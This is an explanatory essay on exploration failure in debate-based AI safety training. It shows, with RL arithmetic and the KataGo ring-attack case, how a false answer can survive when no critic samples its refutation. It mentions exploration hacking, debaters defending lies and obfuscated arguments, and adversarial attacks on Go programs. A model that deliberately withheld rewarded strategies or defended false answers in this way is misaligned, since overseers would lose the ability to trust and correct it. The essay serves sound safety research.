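# Exploration failure in debate training: when no debater finds the argument that exposes a lie

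## Debate training and what the optimal-play argument assumes

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. The judge's verdict is the reward for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a debater defending a false answer would lose because its opponent would point out what is wrong with it. That may not happen if there is an exploration failure, in which training misses a high-reward strategy because the model never, or almost never, tries it. In debate, the missed strategy may be the one argument that would have exposed a lie.

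The argument that exposes a lie can be very short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between the author and the reviewer of a pull request, a proposed change to a piece of software. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step and cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A judge who could not have followed the whole pull request can quickly check the version number.

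Suppose the reviewer never writes that last sentence. It objects to variable names, a missing test and an input that turns out to be harmless, and the author answers each objection correctly. The judge sees a clear trace, a page of documentation and several failed objections, and rules for the author. The verdict is reasonable given the debate, but the code is still broken. Training then makes the winning answer more likely, and keeps doing so as long as the reviewer's objections miss the bug.

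*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty as outputting correct answers. By that definition, a lie is a false answer that a debater defends, whether or not the debater intends to deceive. A refutation is a true argument that shows any judge who hears and understands it that the answer is false.

### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, a zero-sum game, both debaters receive the same question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The pull-request case is an asymmetric variant in which a proposer gives the answer and a critic argues against it.

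The debate is only needed during training. Once people are using the model, it can stop after stating its answer. Users then see the answer without a critic's objections, so they rely on false answers having earned less reward than true ones in training.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each line is easy to understand, and each may flip the judge's opinion. A short exchange like this can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments about beaches, temperatures and seasons, because a strong player goes straight to the consideration that decides the matter. The outcome can therefore depend on a single sentence,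 and if Bob never mentions expedited passports, Bali loses even if it is the better choice.

### Why honesty should win at optimal play

The argument for honesty rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does hold, a perfect opponent will respond to a false opening answer with the reply that exposes it. The liar may deny the reply, but that denial is also false and can be refuted in turn, until the dispute reaches a point small enough for the judge to settle directly. A debater who expects perfect opposition therefore does best to open with the truth and defend it as clearly as possible, and no one has to tell the judge in advance which answer is right.

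A mathematical version makes the assumption visible. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice states x and Bob replies y, with 1 for a win by Alice and 0 for a win by Bob. With perfect players, Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that she has some statement x that wins against every possible reply y. Longer debates add alternating quantifiers. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal play before a fast but limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer with no opponent present can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to cover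 all of PSPACE.

Counting primes shows how debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number and how many there are up to half of it, which gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob names a half with a wrong count. They repeat this with the chosen half, then with half of that, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 2^100 numbers takes about a hundred splits. At each step, Bob must know which half has a wrong count. The theorem assumes he can work this out, because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

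In the theorem, y ranges over every possible reply Bob could give, but in a training run it covers only the replies the current critic writes. If only one reply defeats a false statement, the statement loses under optimal play but wins every debate against a critic that never writes that reply.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper does not address this gap. Two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed in turn. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels. When the programs debated and the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters had no training and chose their pixels by tree search, running 10,000 simulated continuations per move with full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues describe the set-up as a model of debaters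 with no generalisation error. Each move is a choice among the lit pixels of a small image, so a search can try them all, which it could not do with every possible argument in English.

### Which strategies training finds

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. In debate training, a strategy is a model's whole way of playing across all questions, as determined by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth at every equilibrium. They separately hope that some form of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, can find an approximate equilibrium, and that training is stable around it. Even if someone proved that honesty is the best strategy in the game, a particular run could still end with two debaters who play something else, because the proof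 would not establish which strategies training reaches and keeps.

The usual way to look for an equilibrium is self-play, which means training a model against current or past copies of itself. Self-play suits debate well because using the same weights for both debaters keeps them equal in strength, whereas a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also provides a curriculum, since a debater need only beat an opponent about as good as itself. The drawback is that if one copy would hardly ever write an argument, the other would hardly ever write it either, and there is no outside opponent to introduce it.

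Within self-play, the learning step itself is simple. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic loop for language models: the model generates outputs, a reward signal scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights accordingly. Policy-gradient methods do this by raising the probability of sampled outputs that scored above average and lowering the probability of those that scored below. The plainest version, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* sets out in code, comes to this formula:

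$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and Δθ is the change to them. The model has sampled N outputs, y_i is one of them, r_i is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward in the batch. Moving the weights in the direction of the last factor makes y_i more probable. In debate, y_i is one debater's side of an exchange and r_i represents whether that debater won.

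The sum includes only outputs that the model actually wrote, so a refutation that no critic sampled contributes nothing to it, however high a reward it would have earned. Training can still make such a refutation more likely indirectly, because all outputs depend on the same weights. If the judge rewards a complaint about one out-of-date dependency, for example, a complaint about another may become more likely before any critic has made it. But this depends on which other outputs are rewarded. Because probabilities must sum to one, a run that mostly rewards objections about style can make the useful objection even less likely.

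Self-play also has no theoretical guarantee of converging on optimal play. Irving and colleagues knew of no result explaining why it should do so stably, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the method, contains the same concession. Reinforcement learning on its own usually assumes a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating the opponent as part of that environment is correct when the opponent is frozen but incorrect when both players change at once, as they normally do in self-play.

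Many convergence guarantees for zero-sum games apply to the average of all the strategies a player has used, not to its current strategy. If both players use no-regret algorithms (learning rules that in the long run do about as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done), their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that classical results mostly take this form. The current strategy may never converge, and *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) describes policies that circle the equilibrium indefinitely. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a learner may drift towards heads until its opponent learns to exploit this, then drift back past the middle towards tails. Over a long run it plays heads and tails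 about equally, but at any given time it may strongly favour one of them. A developer normally releases the latest model and not an average of all the earlier ones, so these guarantees don't cover the released model.

Some learning rules avoid the circling. The 2025 paper constructs one whose final strategy approaches equilibrium at a known rate, but that rate assumes "gradient feedback", in which each player learns how well all its options would have done. A debater learns only the results of the statements it made. Gradient learners can also settle on the wrong strategies, since *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that even zero-sum games can have stable resting points that are not Nash equilibria (the standard name for equilibria in the sense above).

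The practical record of self-play in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 counts against these concerns, and it was the main reason for optimism in 2018. It is good evidence that the method finds strong strategies, but weaker evidence about exploitability, which is how much worse a player would do against a best-response opponent, one built to do as well as possible against that particular player, than at equilibrium.

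Buhl and colleagues separate the two kinds of claim in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of their key claims is that debaters at an approximate global equilibrium make few mistakes, and another is that training has reached such an equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training would support the view that a run has reached a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either debater. A large change might still help, such as a critic taking up a kind of argument it has never used. Although they are arguing for debate, Buhl and colleagues concede that they have no good evidence that gradient descent isn't stuck at a poor local solution.

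### Four reasons a lie can go unexposed

A lie may survive training because the critic never samples the refutation, the judge does not reward it, the critic learns it and later forgets it, or neither debater can compute it. In all four cases, an outside observer would see much the same run of verdicts for the proposer.

The pull-request reviewer in the opening example never samples the refutation, though the underlying model may have all the relevant knowledge. If asked directly whether the production library matches the documentation, it might check and answer correctly, but it doesn't make that check when reviewing code. If every review in a batch loses, each reward equals the average, so each bracket in the formula is zero and the weights do not change. The critic therefore learns nothing from even a thousand such failures. More samples, or more varied ones, could help. This failure is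 accidental, unlike exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues define as a model deliberately leaving highly rewarded strategies untried so that training will not reinforce them.

A critic can also write the refutation and still lose. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by their prior beliefs, so a judge who already accepts a false statement may reject a sound objection to it. They also worry that a judge who has seen one of a debater's points refuted will still believe another that was emotionally convincing, even though the rules intend a single exposed flaw to be enough. The verdict also covers the whole debate, so if a critic states the decisive fact in its opening statement but loses because it muddles its closing one, the update lowers the probability of everything it wrote, including the decisive fact. More sampling doesn't solve these problems, because the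 same judge evaluates every attempt.

Debaters can also lose a skill they learned earlier in training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to point out lies once everyone is honest. They forget because refuting lies earns no reward when there are no lies to refute. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, though Irving and colleagues consider it neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used such a pool, and later versions did not.

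The remaining reason is "obfuscated arguments", a problem that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* after seeing it in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere inside it, such that both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a clean, if artificial, example based on factoring. A number x is the product of two very large primes, and a fast test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and asserts that no interval contains a factor. To win, the critic must name an interval that does, then a smaller one inside it, and so on, which amounts to factoring x, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. The refutation is as short as the one about the library version, since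 the judge only has to multiply two numbers, but it is much harder to find. One look at the production system settles the pull request, and a critic that samples widely enough may stumble on the idea of looking, whereas no realistic amount of sampling will turn up the factors of x. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore change the rules in a protocol called prover-estimator debate, where the critic gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

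## A worked example: one lie, one rare refutation

In a simplified version of the broken pull request example, the proposer always claims, falsely, that the function works. The critic has one good reply, that production runs a different version of the library from the documented one. It writes that reply, in some wording, with probability p, and otherwise writes something useless, such as a complaint about variable names. The judge makes no mistakes and gives the critic a reward of 1 for the refutation and 0 for anything else. The refutation is also easy to compute, and the critic has nothing to forget. The lie can then survive only if training fails to find the reply or to make it more likely.

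### How often the refutation turns up

Reinforcement learning on language models usually draws several outputs for a question before each update. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, drew eight answers to each mathematics problem. Suppose training visits the pull request 20 times and draws eight critiques each time, for a total of 160. If each critique finds the refutation with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^160, which is about 85% at p = 0.001 and about 98% at p = 0.0001.

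| Chance p that one critique contains the refutation | Chance that 160 critiques all miss it | Critiques needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 85% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3/p. A refutation with p = 0.0001 needs 29,956 critiques, which is more than 3,700 visits to the same question at eight critiques a visit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 17,000 problems and generated 8,192 answers per step. At that rate, giving each of 17,000 questions 29,956 critiques would take about 62,000 steps.

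A developer who looks at 160 failed critiques can't tell which row of the table applies. A critic with p = 0.01 would fail 160 times in a row one time in five, and a critic with p = 0 would do so every time. Software testers face the same problem with bugs that no test has yet triggered.

### What the failed critiques teach

The arithmetic assumes that p stays the same over the 20 visits. It mostly would, because equal rewards leave the weights unchanged. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of the policy-gradient formula that takes one group of outputs per question and also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when every reward is 0 or 1, the update from one question comes to

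$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

G is the size of the group and k is the number of outputs that earned a reward. s̄₊ is the average direction to move the weights to make the successful outputs more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the failures. The factor σ scales the update and depends on how evenly the group split between successes and failures. If k is 0 or G, one of the averages doesn't exist, but σ is zero, so the update is too.

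The critic would therefore learn as little from eight refutations as from eight useless critiques. When all eight critiques are useless, the proposer wins every debate with the same lie, so its rewards are also equal, and training on that visit makes it neither more nor less likely to repeat the lie.

Bay and Yearick call such a group silent and give its probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For the pull request, with p = 0.001 and G = 8, the group is silent on 99.2% of visits. Bay and Yearick also calculate that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8 across 215,608 ordinary mathematics problems with known success rates. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that in one training run with groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early on and about 35% still were at the end.

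The weights can change even when the reward signal is zero. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty can still act when all the rewards are equal. It pulls the critic back towards the reference model. That could restore a refutation that training had made rarer, but it wouldn't by itself make the refutation more common than it is in the reference model.

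Some recent methods discard silent groups. DAPO draws extra problems, drops those whose answers were all right or all wrong, and fills the batch with the rest. This gave the largest single gain among its techniques, raising the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Dropping silent groups makes sense for average performance because they waste computation, but training would discard the pull request on 99.2% of visits, leaving the critic no better off. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes hard problems under a fixed group size as "statistically destined to yield no signal and be discarded", and proposes giving harder problems more samples.

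According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), sampling one question until the group contains both a success and a failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That is about 1,000 critiques at p = 0.001 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001. Dropping groups with only successes or only failures also skews what the critic learns from the rest. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard problems this magnifies the penalty on wrong outputs far more than the reward for right ones, so the model mainly learns to avoid errors it has already made.

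*NGRPO* (2025) changes the calculation so that the model learns even from a group of attempts that all failed, by moving away from them. How much this helps depends on how varied the useless critiques are. Suppose 90% of the critic's output is one complaint about variable names. If training removes that complaint and spreads its share proportionally over everything else, every other critique becomes ten times as likely, and p rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. If the critic instead has thousands of useless objections, each rare, removing the few it happened to write barely changes p.

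### How fast the critic learns

Now suppose that sampling is free and training follows the exact expected gradient at every step. Learning is still slow at first. Give the critic a single adjustable number, its logit θ, which sets the probability of the refutation through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the critic writes the refutation half the time, and at θ ≈ −9.2 it does so once in 10,000. Let Δ be the extra reward that the refutation earns over a useless critique, and η the learning rate. The expected reward is then Δp plus a constant, and the derivation takes three steps:

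$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The first equation is a property of the logit. The second holds because gradient ascent moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. Multiplying the two gives the third, which has two factors of p. Both slow learning when p is small. The critic seldom tries the refutation, so the expected push on θ is weak, and a given change in θ hardly alters a probability that is already close to zero.

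Integrating from a starting value p₀ up to one half gives the time the climb takes. With ηΔ = 1 it is

$$T(p_0) = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

From p₀ = 0.1 the critic needs about 13 units of time. From 0.01 it needs 108, from 0.001 about 1,000, and from 0.0001 about 10,000. When refutations are rare, the first term accounts for nearly all of this time, so a refutation that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn. Half of those 10,000 units pass while p rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and 90% pass before it reaches 0.001. A developer who plotted the critic's win rate would see a flat line for most of the run.

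At p = 0 the speed is zero. The same is true for any player that always plays one strategy, because it has no results from another strategy to compare. A proposer that always lies and a critic that always complains about variable names are therefore at a stationary point, where the expected update is zero for both. The critic could win every debate by switching to the refutation, so this point is not an equilibrium. A finite logit keeps p above zero, so the critic in this model eventually escapes, but the closer p starts to zero, the more slowly it moves at first.

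With real samples, the critic's logit stays still for a long time and then jumps. At p = 0.0001, a group of eight contains a refutation about once in 1,250 visits. When it contains exactly one, GRPO raises the logit by √7/8, or about 0.33 with η = 1, which multiplies the odds of the refutation by 1.4. The critic would need roughly 28 such groups to reach even odds. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update is about 0.11 and the critic needs roughly 84 groups. Bay and Yearick saw the same difference in a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, where GRPO improved on the hardest ones and the version without the division stalled. Training systems also limit the size of each update. According to DAPO, the usual setting lets a word choice with probability 0.01 rise to only 0.012.

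In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that a learner with a separate logit for each option eventually reaches the best option if it follows exact gradients. After t steps, its expected reward falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best option's lowest probability during training. They also prove that the shortfall can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. With c = 0.0001, the bound is 100 million divided by t, so it is uninformative until t passes 100 million. The bound covers the worst case, though, and the critic with two options reaches even odds in about 25,000 steps at the learning rate used in their proof.

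A third option can slow learning further. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In a debate, these could be a refutation that always wins, a weaker objection that wins nine times in ten, and a useless remark that wins one time in ten. The learner starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Training first shifts it towards the weaker objection and makes the refutation even rarer, and the learner takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from that objection. If the first two starting shares are swapped, it is close to the best option after 100 steps.

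This happens because each logit changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its reward above the average. The average reward at the start is 0.149, so the refutation's logit rises at 0.01 × 0.851, about 0.009, and the weaker objection's at 0.05 × 0.751, about 0.038, more than four times as fast. As the weaker objection becomes more likely, the average reward climbs towards 0.9, and the refutation's advantage shrinks from 0.851 to about 0.1. By then the critic is winning most of its debates, so it would look like a success.

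Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove a harsher result for tasks with long sequences of decisions. They construct a task with at most three actions at each point, start the learner with all actions equally likely and give it exact gradients. The number of steps it needs to come within 0.07 of the best average reward is still at least

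$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |S| is the number of situations the learner can be in, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many decisions ahead still matter. The task is a chain in which each key situation takes at least about as long to learn as the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 steps for one link would become about 32,000 for a later one and 5.6 million for the one after that.

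Li and colleagues deliberately chose a hard task, and their theorem requires a horizon of more than 25 decisions, so it doesn't show that a debate of a few turns would be this slow. They also show that the natural policy gradient avoids the plain method's blow-up. It measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits. In the one-logit model, this correction cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the speed of θ, so the critic's p rises from 0.0001 to one half in about 9 units of time instead of 10,000.

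But that calculation also uses the exact gradient. A real run has to sample the refutation before it can learn from it, which takes 10,000 critiques on average at p = 0.0001. A better update rule can increase how much the debater learns from the first refutation, but it doesn't help the debater find it sooner.

The proposer's incentive to be honest also depends on p. If the true answer always won, lying would lower the proposer's win rate by only p, which at 0.0001 is one debate in 10,000. Even a small rate of judge error could outweigh that. If the judge wrongly rejected the true answer once in 100 debates, lying would win more often until p rose above 0.01.

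### One verdict for several turns

A refutation may need more than one good turn. The critic might first have to get the author to say which version of the documentation the argument relies on, then ask which version runs in production, and then point out the mismatch. If the critic takes each step with probability 5%, it completes all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 debates. The chance that this never happens in 160 debates is again 98%, although no single step is especially rare.

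The single verdict covers every turn, and GRPO gives the same score to every token in an output, where a token is a word fragment that the model writes. In 8,000 debates, about 400 will open with the right question, 20 of those will continue with the right follow-up, and one will also get the third turn right. The critic loses the other 399, and their good openings get the same score as a complaint about variable names. In the one debate that the critic wins, any pointless remark it made gets as much credit as the three turns that mattered. Only further wins without the remark can separate it from the useful turns.

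The one-logit model extends to this case. Give the critic a separate logit for each of the three turns, all starting at the same probability q. Each logit's push is now proportional to the chance that all three turns go right, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,q^4(1-q)^2$$

With ηΔ = 1 again, raising the probability of each turn from q = 0.05 to 0.5 takes about 3,100 units of time. A one-turn refutation that also started at 0.05 would take 25. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that debaters that started out giving wrong answers recovered the correct ones more slowly when debates were longer. Sampling several continuations from the same opening would show which turn made the difference, but would require more samples.

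### Learning the refutation from other lies

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the critic can learn about this pull request only from its own critiques of it. The main objection is that the same weights write every critique, so the critic can also learn from other pull requests. In some of them the mismatch is easy to notice, perhaps because the version number appears in the proposed change itself, and wins there can teach the critic to check versions everywhere. On this view, the relevant p is the chance of raising a general kind of objection, which is much higher than the chance of writing one particular sentence, and training samples it on thousands of questions.

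The one-logit model can show how large the effect of transfer might be. Suppose the refutation starts at p = 0.1 on an easy pull request and p = 0.0001 on the hard one, and every change in the critic's logit on the easy case carries over in full to the hard case. Training takes about 120 units of time to raise the easy case from 0.1 to 0.99, which multiplies the odds by 891. The same multiplication brings the hard case to about 0.08, even if the critic never refutes the hard lie during that time. Direct learning on the hard case then raises it to 0.5 in another 16 units, for a total of less than 140 units, compared with 10,000 without transfer. If only half of the change carries over, the hard case reaches about 0.003 and needs roughly 350 more units. If half of the change carries over with its sign reversed, the refutation becomes 30 times rarer on the hard case, which then takes about 300,000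 units to reach 0.5.

There is evidence that something like this happens. In the run that *Don't Waste Mistakes* describes, the share of all-wrong groups fell from nearly 45% to about 35%. An all-wrong group gives no reward signal, so some of the improvement probably came from training on other problems, though some may have come from occasional groups on the same problems that happened to include a correct answer. Liu and colleagues filtered out problems whose answers all earned the same reward, and their models still improved on mathematics benchmarks other than the set they trained on. The setting was favourable, though, because the reward came from known answers rather than a judge, and competition problems have a lot in common with one another. Even so, about a third of the groups in *Don't Waste Mistakes* still gave no reward signal at the end of the run.

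Transfer has to start from a question where the critic already writes the right kind of objection often enough to earn a reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, tested a case with hardly any such starting point. They trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number, then retrained it with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct digit. The network used the same weights for all images, so anything it learned on one image could help with others. Ordinary policy gradient still ended with more errors the longer the earlier training had lasted. Mei and Osband's own update rule, which gives failures less weight the more unlikely they were, recovered equally well however long that training had lasted. A critic that never checks versions in any review is in much the same position as that network.

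Transfer also requires the critic to recognise when the objection applies. Mei and Osband give a small example with two equally frequent situations, in which a single shared parameter sets how often the learner takes a certain action. The reward for the action is 10 in the first situation and -100 in the second, an average of -45, so ordinary policy gradient drives the action's probability to zero in both. They constructed the example to show a weakness in their own rule, and zero is the best that a single shared parameter can do, but the learner still gives up the action in the situation where it would be rewarded. A critic that can't tell from a pull request whether the versions differ would have the same problem. It would raise the mismatch in many reviews where there is none and lose those debates, and training would make it stop raising the mismatch altogether.

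Some refutations don't belong to a general kind. A critic can make a habit of checking the version, but the fact that exposes a false claim about a chemical reaction may be an exception specific to that reaction. Winning debates about other reactions could teach the critic to look for exceptions, which would help if it already knows the exception and only has to think to mention it. It would help much less if the critic has to construct an argument unlike any it has won with before.

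In debate, the proposer is learning too. As the critic gets better at checking versions, lies that a version check exposes start to lose and the proposer stops telling them, while lies that the critic's habits don't expose keep winning. The false answers left at the end of training are therefore not a random sample of the original ones, because training has removed those that the critic learned to expose. A critic could do well on a large set of ordinary lies, including new ones, and still miss most of the lies that its own opponent has learned to tell.

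## The cyclic-group weakness in the Go program KataGo

KataGo, an openly available program for the board game Go, is a well-studied case of strong self-play that failed to find a simple refutation. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to match the search's preferred moves and predict the winner. By 2022, KataGo had played about 57 million such games.

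Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained a second program solely to beat it. They estimate that the frozen network played better than any human once it had more than 128 visits per move. At 4,096 visits per move, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the second program.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy group removes the whole group from the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

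The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a closed ring, which Go players call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the remaining empty points around it, and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to escape, for example by capturing some of the stones that surround the ring, and Wang and colleagues think a human would easily see the danger. But KataGo usually plays elsewhere. Its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. That estimate is like a false answer in a debate, and the moves that capture the ring are a refutation that anyone who knows the rules can follow. Although people had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, Wang and colleagues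 knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

### How the attacker learned it

The attacker started with random weights and played only against frozen copies of KataGo. The researchers trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its look-ahead search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the weights.

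An untrained player loses nearly every game against KataGo, so its results carry as little information as a group of critiques that all failed. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the final version, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. They also trained the attacker's network to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it learned even from lost games.

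Wang and colleagues' first attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new attacker found the cyclic-group weakness.

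The ring attack beat the patched KataGo in all 1,048 games without search and in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. More search lowered the attacker's win rate only slowly. Against the unpatched program, it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

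The attacker is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about beginner level. A ranking by general strength would therefore not have identified it as a threat to KataGo.

People can copy the attack. The team's Go expert learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on the server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

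### Why self-play missed it

Self-play should remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a player that finds one will keep using it until its copy learns to defend. No one has established why self-play did not remove the cyclic-group weakness. A plausible explanation is that both copies use the same network. If that network rates the ring as safe, the player that could attack it has no reason to play the dozens of moves needed to surround it. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, so it seldom reaches the capture, and the network seldom trains on a game that would correct its estimate.

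Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, similarly suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program in a local equilibrium. They reached this view after testing a rival explanation from KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety from local patterns and so make errors on large groups. They trained a professional-strength Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and a version of the ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This makes self-play the likelier cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

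The first attempt to repair KataGo also supports the exploration account. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. The network could evidently learn the defence once the positions appeared in its games.

But KataGo learned too narrow a defence. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker recovered by using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues kept testing newer networks and tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. These tests used different search budgets, so the win rates below aren't directly comparable.

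| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | same attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new attacker that doesn't use a ring | 512 | 91% |
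| KataGo, May 2024 | ring attacker with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The attacker without a ring used what Tseng and colleagues call a gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat, though it won only 4% of games when that program had 4,096 visits. More search also helped the December 2023 network against its ring attacker. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, reports that the attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

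By the ninth round, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker. To a human, the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are no harder to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over reliably to the next. The missing examples therefore explain why KataGo had no defence in 2022, but not why it kept losing after it had seen many rings. This weakens the hope that a critic's practice on easy lies will transfer to hard ones, since a critic that learns to catch one kind of version mismatch may still miss the next.

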